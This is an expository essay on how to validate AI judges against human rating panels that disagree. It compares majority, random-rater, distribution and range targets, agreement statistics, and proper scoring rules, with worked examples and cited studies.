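# What It Should Mean for an AI Judge to Match a Disagreeing Human Panel

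## What is an AI judge compared with, and why do its human raters disagree?

An AI judge is a language model that rates text in place of a person. Given instructions and text, usually the output of another AI system, it picks one of a short list of permitted answers. It may rate a single text (is this chatbot reply toxic, yes or no?) or compare two (is reply A better than reply B, worse, or about as good?). Developers and researchers use AI judges because they are faster and cheaper than human raters, and because a team can rerun the evaluation each time the system under test changes.

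An AI judge's ratings are useful only to the extent that they can stand in for human ratings. This would be simple to check if people agreed with one another, but they often disagree, and for some texts they have good reasons to.

The people who rate the same text form a *panel*, which is a sample from a larger population of raters, such as the users of a chatbot in one country or all licensed radiologists. A *verdict* is the single option that a rater, human or machine, gives for an item. An item's *label distribution* is the share of the population that gives each possible verdict. Suppose 55% of a rater population calls a chatbot reply acceptable, 30% borderline and 15% unacceptable. It is not obvious which of these three verdicts a good judge should return, or whether one verdict is enough.

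### From many verdicts to one label

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, describe how evaluators normally check a judge. They assemble a validation corpus, a set of items that resembles the texts the judge will later rate. Several people rate each item, and so does the judge. The evaluators then reduce the human ratings to one "gold label" per item and count how often the judge's verdict matches it. If the count is high enough, they use the judge to rate texts that no person has rated. The judge is therefore compared with a summary of the panel's ratings, and the result depends a good deal on how the evaluators summarise them.

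A *hard label* keeps a single verdict for each item, normally the most frequent one. The reply in the example becomes "acceptable", or (1, 0, 0) as a vector over the three options. A *soft label* keeps the share of raters who chose each option, which here is (0.55, 0.30, 0.15). Guerdan and colleagues report that hard labels are the status quo in validating AI judges. They found soft labels in work on other machine-learning systems, but rarely in work on AI judges. A reply that 98% of raters accept and one that 55% accept get the same hard label.

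The same ratings can also produce different hard labels, depending on the rule for combining them. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three law-trained annotators read 220 US Supreme Court opinions and answered fourteen questions about the legal philosophy in each. Every question offered two opposed tendencies and a third option for "unknown or hard to say". Because the task is partly subjective, the researchers kept all three annotators' answers and tried more than one way of combining them. If two annotators choose the same tendency and the third disagrees, a majority rule makes that tendency the label, but the paper's unanimity rule makes the label "hard to say". A model that agrees with the two is therefore right under the majority rule and wrong under the unanimity rule.

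A small panel can miss the population's most common verdict. If three raters are drawn at random from the population in the example, the chance that at least two of them say "acceptable" is only about 57%. About 22% of such panels produce a majority for "borderline" and 6% for "unacceptable", and in the remaining 15% each rater gives a different verdict. Soft labels from three raters are also crude, since the shares can only be in thirds. In a simulation by Guerdan and colleagues, decisions to allow or suppress a text contradicted the population's decision on 30% of items when they were based on one human rating per item. They also describe a single rating per item as current practice when evaluators choose between judges.

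### Agreement beyond chance

A raw agreement rate flatters any judge whose task has one dominant answer. If people accept 95 replies in 100, a program that accepts everything agrees with them 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic for two raters, takes out the agreement that they would reach by chance if each kept to his or her own overall rates of accepting and rejecting:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

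Here p_o is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance alone. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0, which the accept-everything program scores, means agreement at chance level.

Suppose a person and an AI judge each rate ten replies. Both accept seven, both reject one, and each accepts one that the other rejects. Their observed agreement is 0.80. Each accepts eight replies and rejects two, so they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the replies. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

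Krippendorff's alpha does similar work for panels of any size. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement within items, and D_e is the disagreement expected after pooling all the verdicts and dealing them out again at random. Suppose three people rate four replies. All three accept the first two replies, two of the three accept the third, and all three reject the fourth. They disagree only on the third reply, where two of the three pairs of raters differ. Averaged over four replies, D_o is (2/3) / 4 = 0.167. The pool holds eight acceptances and four rejections, so two verdicts drawn from it differ with probability 2 × 8 × 4 / (12 × 11) = 0.485, which is D_e. Alpha is 1 − 0.167 / 0.485, or about 0.66. As with kappa, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance-level agreement, and a panel that disagrees more than chance predicts gets a negative value.

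An alpha of 0.3 can come from a panel of careless people or from careful people who hold different convictions. The statistic doesn't distinguish between the two, but what a judge should do depends heavily on which it is.

### Four targets

When raters disagree about a text, "the judge agrees with people" can mean at least four things. Under the *majority target*, the judge should give the verdict that most raters give. Under the *random-rater target*, it should agree as often as possible with a randomly chosen rater. Under the *distribution target*, it should report the share of raters who gave each verdict, or reproduce those shares over repeated runs. Under the *range target*, it should give a verdict that raters hold or accept as reasonable.

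Validation usually relies on hard gold labels, so it tests whether the judge matches the majority, even if the evaluators did not choose that target deliberately. Matching the majority may be right for some uses, but it is hard to say which target makes sense without knowing why 45% of the raters did not say "acceptable."

### Why raters disagree

Some raters may have made a mistake. A rater who skims, misses a sentence or clicks the wrong button would give a different verdict on a second look.

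Other raters may have read the instructions differently. If the form leaves unclear whether "acceptable" means lawful, polite or helpful, two raters can hold the same opinion of the reply and still tick different boxes. The reply can also be ambiguous, as when a remark could be either a friendly joke or a jab at the user and the text doesn't make clear which.

A fourth source of disagreement is that the form allows only one answer. A rater who finds "acceptable" and "borderline" equally reasonable must still pick one. Guerdan and colleagues treat the resulting variation as separate from error and from real differences in how people see the item.

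Finally, raters may understand the question and the text the same way and still disagree about what a chatbot ought to do. Someone who thinks adults should get frank information about legal but risky diets will accept a reply that a rater with other priorities rejects.

Researchers distinguish the causes of rater disagreement in slightly different ways. Plank, in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), reserves the term "human label variation" for *plausible* variation, which excludes slips. The term assumes that people usually give their best judgement, and that they differ because the item is ambiguous, the annotator is uncertain, people truly disagree, or several answers are correct. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) instead separates what a rater believes the right label to be from how consistently the rater expresses that belief. Both can affect the same verdict, so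 accepting that raters have different views does not rule out errors. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) notes that verdicts vary within one annotator as well as between annotators, and not only in subjective tasks. It declines to classify observed variation as signal or noise in advance. That caution seems right, since a 55/30/15 split does not by itself show what produced it.

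An AI judge has no reason to match raters' careless mistakes, which contain no information about the reply. Copying them would make it a worse judge. But these mistakes do distort the panel's numbers. If three in ten ratings were random clicks, spread evenly over the three options, the considered verdicts behind a 55/30/15 split would be roughly 64/29/7, and opposition to the reply would be about half as common as it appeared.

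There is also little point in matching a split caused by unclear instructions. It makes more sense to rewrite the instructions and ask again. Until then, if a judge and a rater interpret "acceptable" differently, they are answering different questions, and their disagreement is weak evidence about the quality of either.

Ambiguous text is a harder case. The judge has no special reason to match any one reader's interpretation, but disagreement among careful readers reveals that the text is ambiguous, which people who use the ratings may need to know. When raters are forced to choose one answer, the judge should match the set of answers that a rater finds reasonable. The rater's choice among those answers is closer to an artifact of the form, and a model may well break ties differently than people do.

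The case for taking the spread of verdicts seriously is strongest when raters disagree because they hold different values. Neither side was careless, so rereading the reply will not reveal a mistake. Different groups may also hold different values, so whoever builds the panel has to choose which people the judge is compared with, and a judge that matches the panel on such an item may not match other groups.

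### Telling the sources apart

The most direct test for slips is to ask the same person twice. *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), a dataset paper about pictures of events, did this with confidence scores. It gave the six annotators who had labelled the most images a random subset of those images again. The rank correlation between an annotator's earlier and later scores was 0.788, compared with 0.673 between different annotators across the two versions of the task. If people were perfectly consistent, the first figure would be 1, so some of the apparent disagreement between annotators comes from each person's own inconsistency. The rest reflects stable differences between individuals. Six people and a picture task are weak evidence for a general ratio, but the same method can be used for text without any change.

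Repeat ratings only partly explain why raters disagree. A rater torn between two reasonable options may switch from one day to the next and look careless. A rater with a firm reading of an ambiguous sentence will repeat a verdict as reliably as a rater with firm values, so repeat ratings can't show whether a disagreement comes from interpretation or values.

Asking annotators for their reasons does more to separate error from real disagreement. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled 500 items for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They wrote 1,933 explanations for their labels, then reviewed their own label-explanation pairs and those of their peers, and rejected the ones that did not hold up. Many labels were rejected, and peers also rejected most of the "entailment" and "contradiction" labels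 that annotators had rejected in their own work. An average of 1.50 different labels per item remained after self-checking, and 1.28 after checking by peers, so some of the original variation was error and some was not. The gap between the two averages consists of labels that the annotators who gave them stood by but their peers did not accept.

AI judges also need the repeat test. Haldar and Hockenmaier, in *Rating Roulette*, found that language models used as judges give inconsistent scores across repeated runs, and that in the worst case the scores are almost arbitrary. A judge that wavers between "acceptable" and "borderline" may just be noisy, even when human raters are split between the same two labels.

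For unclear instructions the natural experiment is to clarify them and see what happens to the disagreement.

### Fourteen coding tasks, thirteen models

The largest set of evidence on this point comes from political science, where researchers routinely classify speeches, manifestos and memos using a codebook, a written set of rules for assigning labels. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) used fourteen peer-reviewed studies that rely on text classification. Thirteen appeared in three leading political science journals between 2018 and 2025. They added the fourteenth, on whether speakers at the United Nations frame climate change as a security threat, as a hard case because that concept is unlikely to appear much in models' training data.

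The researchers took one concept and 100 random texts from each study. Everyone who coded the texts answered the same yes-or-no question about each one, using the same codebook. Thirteen language models, ranging from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), coded all the texts. So did three PhD students with training in political science, who did not discuss difficult cases or look anything up. In addition, 165 crowd workers in the United States each coded 20 texts from one task. For each task, the researchers chose the 10 texts on which the models agreed most and the 10 on which they agreed least.

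The three coders agreed very well on some tasks and hardly at all on others. Their alpha was 0.87 for whether a campaign message attacks the opponent, but −0.02, no better than chance, for whether a parliamentary speech uses emotive rhetoric. Alpha can be low even when coders agree on most texts, if one label is rare. In four studies where fewer than 14% of the labels were positive, coders agreed on more than 85% of texts and still scored an alpha below 0.45. The researchers split the studies into two groups of seven at an alpha of 0.4 and compared the models with the coders in each group.

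| | Seven studies with higher coder agreement | Seven studies with lower coder agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Average alpha between coders | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between models and coders (without Mistral 7B) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models' agreement with one coder when the other two agree | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Models' agreement with one coder when the other two differ | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Disagreement between models when coders are unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
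| Disagreement between models when coders split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

Models agree more with people when people agree more with each other, and this also holds for individual texts. Nakamura and colleagues set one coder aside, sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed, and compared each model with the coder they had set aside. The models did much worse on texts where the other two disagreed. The last two rows use Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer yes. It ranges from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly.

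The researchers conclude from this that a model's departure from a human label should not automatically count as an error, because another careful person might well have disagreed with the label too. The data support that conclusion, but they are weaker evidence that the models reproduce the spread of human opinion. An average impurity of 0.25 is about what two dissenters among thirteen models would produce, so the models disagree with one another more than usual on texts that divide people, but not necessarily in similar proportions. The main comparison, alpha between a model and individual coders, is closest to the random-rater target, and a model can score well on it without being able to predict how large the minority is.

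A text may be hard without being ambiguous, if it has a right answer that both the students and the models tend to miss. Results from five subject specialists with doctorates partly answer this concern. The researchers recruited two for the climate task and three for one on fiscal policy, and had them code the same 20 texts per task that the crowd workers had seen. The specialists agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models agreed. Where the models disagreed, the specialists' agreement fell to 60%, the same as the three student coders', so expertise did not resolve the disagreement.

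On those two tasks, by contrast, crowd workers agreed with one another only 60% of the time on the easy texts and 66% on the hard ones, when a coin toss would give 50%. Disagreement that is just as common on easy texts as on hard ones looks more like inattention or a poor grasp of the codebook than a response to ambiguity. Over all fourteen tasks, crowd disagreement was 14 points higher on the texts that most divided the models, so crowd workers did respond to ambiguity, but their agreement with the three coders was consistently lower than the models'. The study had already excluded everyone who failed its attention checks, so even a screened validation panel of crowd workers may contain a fair amount of noise that no judge should reproduce.

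The codebook experiment used one of the tasks with low agreement, in which coders decide whether a piece of advice to US leaders in a Cold War crisis is about the adversary's domestic politics and resolve or about military matters. One of the researchers wrote a fuller codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules for inclusion and exclusion, and guidance on mixed cases. The three coders and the thirteen models then classified the same texts again. Alpha between the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also moved closer to the coders, several to between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, got worse, possibly because they couldn't apply the longer rules.

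So more than half of the gap between that panel and perfect agreement would remain after a purely cosmetic edit, but a real rewrite of the rules closed about half of it. This effect is striking because the texts and the coders stayed the same. It should be read with caution, since it comes from one task, the coders were seeing the texts for a second time, and the author of the new rules belonged to the research team that applied them. However, the models had no memory of the first round, and most of them also moved closer to the coders, so familiarity with the texts is unlikely to explain the whole change.

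The study's three coders were its authors, who knew their own hypotheses and had no pilot round or joint training of the kind that coding teams normally get. The human benchmark is therefore probably lower than a trained team would set, a limit the authors acknowledge in part. The benchmark still looks reasonable for this kind of work, based on two checks. Three of the studies had original human labels for the same concept, and there the authors disagreed with the original coders no more than they disagreed with each other. The authors also repeated the exercise on three other datasets, using codebooks written by other researchers. In one of these, on nostalgia in party manifestos, alpha was 0.55 among the authors and 0.56 among the four original coders, and GPT-5.5 reached 0.54 with the original coders.

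Most of this work, though, depends on definitions rather than value judgements. Whether a survey answer mentions taxes, or a World Bank loan condition concerns fiscal policy, depends on how the category is defined, and the researcher who needs the data is entitled to define it. Zheng and colleagues' study of Supreme Court opinions comes somewhat closer to value judgement and finds a similar pattern. Their annotators agreed on 69% of paired answers, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure similar to Cohen's kappa, but for more than two raters) of 0.474, and the five questions with the highest human agreement were also the five on which models agreed most with humans. But the annotators were still reporting the philosophy expressed in a court opinion, not their own.

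If the three coders had been asked whether a chatbot reply is acceptable, a longer codebook could still have raised their agreement, but partly by telling them whose standard to apply. Nakamura and colleagues warn of a similar problem in their own field, where a rule that codes every unclear text as "no" may increase agreement while making the measurement less valid. For texts that stay ambiguous, they propose leaving the label open and reporting bounds. If 30 texts in 100 are a clear yes and 20 are ambiguous, the share of yes lies between 30% and 50%. For the reply that divides its raters 55/30/15, rewriting the codebook can show how much of the split came from the wording of the question. If the rest comes from what the raters value, a stricter rule would hide their disagreement from the evaluator without resolving it.

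## Do the four targets reward different judges?

Suppose the instructions are now as clear as anyone can make them, and the population still splits 55/30/15 between calling the reply "acceptable", "borderline" and "unacceptable". A developer wants to choose among several candidate judges. Whether the choice of target changes which judge wins depends largely on the form of answer the judge may give. Most judges must return a single verdict, so that case comes first.

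### One verdict per item

Write p_k for the share of the population that gives verdict k. If the judge answers k, a randomly drawn rater agrees with probability p_k, so "acceptable" earns 0.55 on average, "borderline" 0.30 and "unacceptable" 0.15. The best strategy under the random-rater target is to give the most common verdict every time. Mixing verdicts doesn't help. A judge that gives verdict k with probability q_k agrees with a random rater at the rate

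Σ q_k p_k

This is a weighted average of the shares, so it cannot exceed the largest share. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) also proves this bound for finite panels.

The majority target has the same optimum by definition. This may disappoint a developer who picked the random-rater target to give dissenters some weight. The 45% who dissent lower the best score any judge can reach, but they don't change which verdict is best.

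A judge that imitates the population labels the item "acceptable" in 55% of its runs, "borderline" in 30% and "unacceptable" in 15%. It agrees with a random rater at the rate Σ p_k², which is 0.55² + 0.30² + 0.15² = 0.415. Two randomly drawn raters agree at the same rate, because a random rater's label follows the same distribution as the judge's. So 0.415 is the human-human baseline for the item, the rate a judge must beat when evaluators ask whether it agrees with people as well as people agree with each other.

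| Judge | Majority target: how often it gives the most common verdict | Random-rater target: agreement with one random rater | Distribution target: total variation distance (lower is better) | Range target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "acceptable" | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.45 | pass |
| Samples from the distribution | 0.55 | 0.415 | 0 | pass |
| Always "borderline" | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 | pass |
| Always "unacceptable" | 0 | 0.15 | 0.85 | pass |

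Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the judge's shares and the population's. It is 0 when the two match and 1 when they have no verdict in common. For a judge that always gives verdict k, it equals 1 − p_k, or one minus the judge's agreement with a random rater. The random-rater and distribution targets therefore rank the three constant judges identically. They differ only on the sampling judge, which is perfect on the distribution target and second on the random-rater target.

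All four judges pass the range target because every verdict has some supporters. In this loose form, the target can't help the developer choose between them. If the developer required support from at least 20% of raters, a verdict of "unacceptable" would fail, and so would the sampling judge in 15% of its runs.

### Why the first judge seems to beat people

The judge that always says "acceptable" agrees with a random rater 55% of the time, while another person does so only 41.5% of the time. An evaluator could truthfully report that the judge exceeds human agreement, even though it has no better insight into the reply than the raters have. It scores higher because it always gives the majority's answer, while some people give minority answers that fewer raters share.

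The same thing happens on any item with an uneven split. Σ p_k² is an average of the shares weighted by the shares themselves, so it never exceeds the biggest share, and it equals it only if all the verdicts that anyone gives are equally common. A judge that always gives the most common verdict will therefore match or beat the human baseline on every item, but its output will not reflect the 45% who disagreed.

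Published comparisons can widen the gap further by scoring the judge and the humans against different things. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), a paper about historical revisionism in language models' answers, concludes that AI judges are at least as consistent as human annotators. Five people independently annotated 30 responses, and agreement among these individuals was 0.560 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected statistic. The AI judges' score of 0.724 instead compares their majority vote with the human majority.

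Part of that gap would appear even if the judge were an ordinary person. The table below uses the 55/30/15 population again and omits panels of three in which each rater gave a different verdict, since these have no majority.

| Compared with | A random rater | A judge that always says "acceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| One other rater | 0.415 | 0.55 |
| The majority of three other raters | 0.46 | 0.67 |
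| The majority of the whole population | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The fair comparison is between scores in the same row. Comparing 0.67 or 1.00 with 0.415 is misleading because a random rater's score also rises when the reference becomes a majority. The rater must also not be part of that majority. In this population, a rater who helped form a three-person majority matches it 74% of the time, which overstates human performance and is just as misleading.

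The effect also appears in real data. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, the study of fourteen political science coding tasks, Krippendorff's alpha between models and people rose by 0.08 on average when the researchers compared the models with the majority vote of the three coders instead of with individual coders. It rose by 0.07 when they compared the models' majority vote with individual coders. These figures can't be subtracted from the gap in *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, which used a different statistic and five raters, but they show that voting on either side raises the score even when the underlying verdicts stay the same.

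The human baseline is also easy to miscalculate. With a small panel, the right estimate is the share of pairs of *different* raters who agree. Summing the squares of the panel's observed shares also counts each rater as agreeing with themselves. For panels of three drawn from the example population, this gives 0.61 on average when the true rate is 0.415, so the judge that always says "acceptable" would seem to fall short of the human baseline.

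### The same best judge, but a different ranking

A developer's choice between the random-rater and majority targets matters even if both have the same optimum. No real judge finds the most common verdict on every item, and imperfect judges can rank differently under the two targets.

In *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) study tasks in which each rater's verdict is a valid judgement and a classifier's value is its average agreement with the population of raters. They prove that scoring a classifier against one random rater per item gives an unbiased estimate of that value, while scoring it against the majority of a panel can distort the estimate. In their counterexample, 60% of raters call every item positive and the classifier always answers "positive". Its true score is 0.6, but its score against panel majorities climbs towards 1 as the panels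 grow. When each item has several raters, they advise scoring the classifier against each rater separately and averaging the scores.

They also prove that panel majorities can rank two classifiers in the wrong order. For example, suppose everyone accepts two of ten replies, and 40% of raters accept each of the other eight. Judge A accepts everything and judge B rejects everything. A is slightly better at matching a random rater, agreeing 52% of the time to B's 48%. But A matches the population's majority verdict on only two replies, while B matches it on eight. Even with panels of only three raters, B agrees with the panel majority 52% of the time and A 48%.

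This happens because the two targets weight errors differently. On a yes-or-no item, an error lowers the random-rater total by the margin between the two camps, which is 0.2 on a 60/40 reply and 1 on a unanimous one. It lowers the majority total by 1 in both cases. Against random raters, A therefore loses 1.6 for its eight errors on 60/40 replies, and B loses 2 for its two errors on unanimous ones. Nobody would want either judge, since the best one accepts the two unanimous replies and rejects the eight split ones, scoring 0.68 against random raters. But a development team choosing between two mediocre judges faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

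Validation against hard labels penalizes every mismatch equally. The appendix to *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) includes other pairs of agreement metrics that violate monotonicity, meaning that a better score on one doesn't guarantee a better score on the other.

### When the judge may report probabilities

A judge could report a distribution instead of a single verdict, such as 55% of raters saying "acceptable", 30% "borderline" and 15% "unacceptable". The evaluator then has to score three numbers against raters who each gave a single answer.

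Weather forecasters have long had this problem, since they may forecast a 30% chance of rain but the day turns out either wet or dry. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by "playing the system", that is, by forecasting something they didn't believe. His score squares the difference between each outcome's stated probability and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the rest), then adds up the squares. It runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in the wrong outcome.

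In Brier's example it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster who can't tell the occasions apart does best by stating a 30% chance every time, which gives an average loss of 0.42. Stating 20% every time gives 0.44. Forecasting no rain every time gives 0.60 by the same formula, even though it would be right seven times in ten.

With raters in place of rainy days, the same score works for an AI judge. If the judge reports shares q_k and the evaluator checks them against one random rater, the expected loss is

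(1 − Σ p_k²) + Σ (p_k − q_k)²

The judge can't control the first part, which is the probability that two random raters disagree (0.585 for the example reply). The second part is zero only if the judge reports the true shares. So a judge that reports 55/30/15 has an expected loss of 0.585, and one that reports certainty in "acceptable" has an expected loss of 0.90. This reverses the earlier result, in which the judge that always said "acceptable" beat the one that reproduced the distribution. The raters are the same and the evaluator still looks at one of them at a time, so the reversal comes from changing the permitted answer and the scoring rule.

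Statisticians call such a rule *strictly proper*. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and as strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterised these rules for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, and during the 1970s they became a standard way to assess forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology.

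The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the judge assigned to the rater's verdict. For the example reply, reporting the true shares has an expected loss of 0.97 (using natural logarithms), while reporting 98/1/1 has an expected loss of 2.08. Reporting certainty in "acceptable" has an infinite expected loss, because some raters will give another verdict. The log score therefore penalizes a judge that gives a minority verdict almost no probability much more severely than the Brier score does. But if the judge is right to do so and one rater clicks that verdict by accident, that click can dominate the average loss. The Brier score is therefore probably safer for panels with much careless rating.

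### Scores that seem to reward the distribution

The zero-one score, a familiar measure, checks whether the judge gave its highest probability to the rater's verdict. Gneiting and Raftery classify it as proper but not strictly proper. A judge that reports 55/30/15 and one that reports 98/1/1 both score 0.55 on the example reply. Evaluators who collect probabilities but keep only the top answer have gone back to the majority verdict and can't tell which of these judges is overconfident.

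The linear score is the probability that the judge gave to the rater's verdict. Gneiting and Raftery show that the continuous version of this score is improper "despite its intuitive appeal", and that it encourages forecasters to overstate the probability of the most likely outcomes. For a list of verdicts, the expected score is Σ q_k p_k, which is also the agreement rate of a judge that varies its answers. So a team that runs its judge many times per item and averages the agreement with human raters is using the linear score. This favours a judge that never varies, even if the team wants one that varies as people do, because agreement rises from 0.415 to 0.55 as the judge stops giving minority verdicts.

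Tallying the runs into shares before applying the Brier score largely fixes this, as long as there are enough runs. With ten independent runs, a judge that samples perfectly from the human distribution has an expected loss of about 0.64, slightly above the ideal 0.585. With two runs, its expected loss is 0.88, barely better than the 0.90 for a judge that always answers "acceptable". With one run, it is 1.17, which is again worse than the constant judge.

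The best report also depends on how the labels were made, because a strictly proper score rewards reporting the distribution that produced them. If the evaluator replaces individual verdicts with the majority of three-person panels and drops the three-way splits, the best report for the example reply changes from 55/30/15 to roughly 67/25/7. With very large panels, it is certainty in "acceptable". An evaluator who combines the ratings before scoring can therefore train or select for overconfidence even with the right scoring rule.

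The evaluator doesn't need to know the true shares for any item. If there are many items, one honest rating drawn at random for each is enough to reward a judge for reporting the true shares, because the unavoidable part of the loss is the same for every judge scored on the same items. Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing scores across sets of cases that differ in how predictable they are. For example, a Brier loss of 0.585 is the best a judge can expect on the example reply, but it would be a terrible score on a reply that everybody rates the same.

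### When the verdicts are numbers

Many judges rate text on a numerical scale, where the best single answer can depend on the error measure. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), Gneiting sets out the standard result that forecasting the mean minimizes squared error on average, while forecasting the median minimizes absolute error.

If we code "unacceptable" as 1, "borderline" as 2 and "acceptable" as 3, the mean verdict is 2.4 and the median is 3. For a judge that may only give whole numbers, "borderline" has a lower expected squared error than "acceptable" (0.70 against 0.90), but "acceptable" has the lower expected absolute error (0.60 against 0.70). A developer could therefore get either answer from the same raters by switching the error measure, which takes one line of evaluation code.

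The problem gets worse as opinion polarises. Suppose 55% of raters give a reply 5 out of 5 and 45% give it 1. The mean is 3.2, so a judge limited to whole numbers minimises squared error by answering 3, a score that nobody gave. The judge would look moderate and well calibrated from its error figures, but if the range target accepts only scores that raters gave, it would fail that target on every such reply.

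Gneiting illustrates the danger with a simulation of a volatile asset price. A statistician knows the process behind the price and forecasts its true mean each day. A pessimist always forecasts 0.05 and an optimist always forecasts 5. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician has by far the lowest squared error, but the pessimist has a slightly lower absolute error than she does (0.96 against 0.97) and the optimist has the lowest relative error. The statistician loses on absolute error because forecasting the median minimizes it in expectation, and she wasn't asked to forecast the median.

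Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters the scoring function in advance or asking them for a specific quantity, such as the mean or a quantile, and scoring them with a function that suits it. The same advice could help with AI judges. An instruction to "rate this reply from 1 to 5" leaves unclear whether the judge should give its own assessment, the average human score or the most common one. Evaluators who then report mean squared error are rewarding predictions of the average without having told the judge to predict it.

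### When the targets coincide

If the raters are unanimous, their verdict is the only best answer under all four targets. If they are divided, the most common verdict is still a best answer under every target, provided that the judge must give one fixed verdict per item, the options have no numerical distances between them, and the range includes any verdict that raters hold. This is true even for the distribution target, because 1 − p_k is smallest for the verdict with the largest share. Under the range target, other answers are also acceptable.

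Without the first condition, the distribution and majority targets reward different judges whenever the panel disagrees, because a judge that can vary its verdict or report shares should no longer put everything on one option. Without the second, the best numerical answer can differ from the most common verdict, depending on the error measure.

Targets need to meet a stricter condition to rank imperfect judges in the same order. On yes-or-no items, the majority and random-rater targets are certain to produce the same ranking if every item has the same margin between the two camps. The more the margins vary, the more the two rankings can differ. At an exact 50/50 split, there is no majority verdict, and every judge agrees with a random rater half the time, whether it always says yes, always says no or tosses a coin. Only the distribution target distinguishes the coin-tossing judge, which has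 a total variation distance of 0, from the other two, which each have a distance of 0.5.

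## When is the majority verdict the right thing to predict?

A judge allowed only one verdict per item usually scores best by giving the most common one. But whether that verdict is worth predicting depends on what the raters disagree about.

### When voting removes errors

The case for predicting the majority verdict is strongest when the question has a right answer. Suppose a chatbot states the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, and raters must say whether the figure is correct. Some will misread the packaging or trust a bad website. If they make these mistakes independently, a majority vote cancels out many of them.

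The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved a version of this in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), his theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. Every voter must have the same probability p of being right, p must be above one half, and the voters must be right or wrong independently of each other. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the size of the panel (counting only odd sizes) and approaches 1. For three raters it is

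p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three raters err independently and are each right 80% of the time, their majority verdict is right 89.6% of the time. With five such raters, it is right 94.2% of the time. A developer who wants correct answers should compare the judge with the majority, since individual verdicts are wrong more often.

Independence is the hard condition to meet. Raters who never speak to each other still read the same reply and the same instructions, and a misleading detail in either pushes them all the same way. Suppose raters are right 75% of the time on four fifths of the items, but only 30% of the time on the rest, where the reply sounds authoritative and is wrong. Each rater is right 66% of the time overall, which meets Condorcet's competence condition. But as the panel grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 80% rather than 100%, because adding raters makes a wrong majority more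 likely on the misleading items. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry rejects the idea that huge groups are infallible, partly because of such common causes, and finds it more plausible that larger groups are more reliable. Wallace, Cai and colleagues, who propose a way to weight annotators' votes, call majority voting optimal when the annotators are unbiased domain experts, which is a demanding standard for a typical panel.

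Panels of AI judges have the same weakness. Baretti, Collodel and Zacché (2026), in *Jawboning the Fed*, used three language models to classify news of politicians' remarks about the US Federal Reserve as pressure for lower interest rates, pressure for higher rates, or not relevant. They kept any label that at least two models chose, and argued that the models' errors were plausibly independent because the models differ in architecture and training data. Their check against three human raters makes that independence doubtful. The human majority rejected 45 of the models' 170 "pressure" labels as not relevant, but found pressure in only 5 of the 70 events that the models had called not relevant. A vote among models can't remove a lean that most of them share. Baretti and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping training data may have correlated the models' errors.

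### When raters want different things

In their handbook chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind these theorems. That assumption is questionable for many of the texts that AI judges rate. If 60% of raters call a reply with frank advice on a risky diet acceptable and 40% disagree because their values differ, adding raters gives a better estimate of the 60%, but it doesn't make "acceptable" any truer, and the 40% haven't made an error that more votes could cancel out.

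Fairness can also justify majority rule. Parliaments and appeal courts vote because they must act despite disagreement. With two options, majority rule is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets one extra vote break a tie in favour of the option it supports. An AI judge that forecasts how such a body will decide should predict the majority verdict, whatever the members' reasons.

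A vote in parliament binds people because its members have the authority to decide, but three crowd workers on a validation panel have no such authority over the chatbot's other users. If they disagree about values, their majority verdict is at most an estimate, and usually a poor one, of what most people in some population prefer.

### How often a small panel finds the majority

If a population splits 60/40 on a reply, the majority of three random raters matches the population's majority with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 64.8%. Five raters raise this to 68.3%. This is Condorcet's formula again, except that p is now the majority's share of the population rather than each rater's chance of being right.

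The same figures set the highest expected score a judge can get on such items, because the evaluator compares the judge with the panel, not the population.

| Expected match with the panel's majority on 60/40 items | 3 raters | 5 raters | 11 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that always knows the population's majority | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% |
| Judge that is right about the population's majority on 80% of items | 58.9% | 61.0% | 65.2% |
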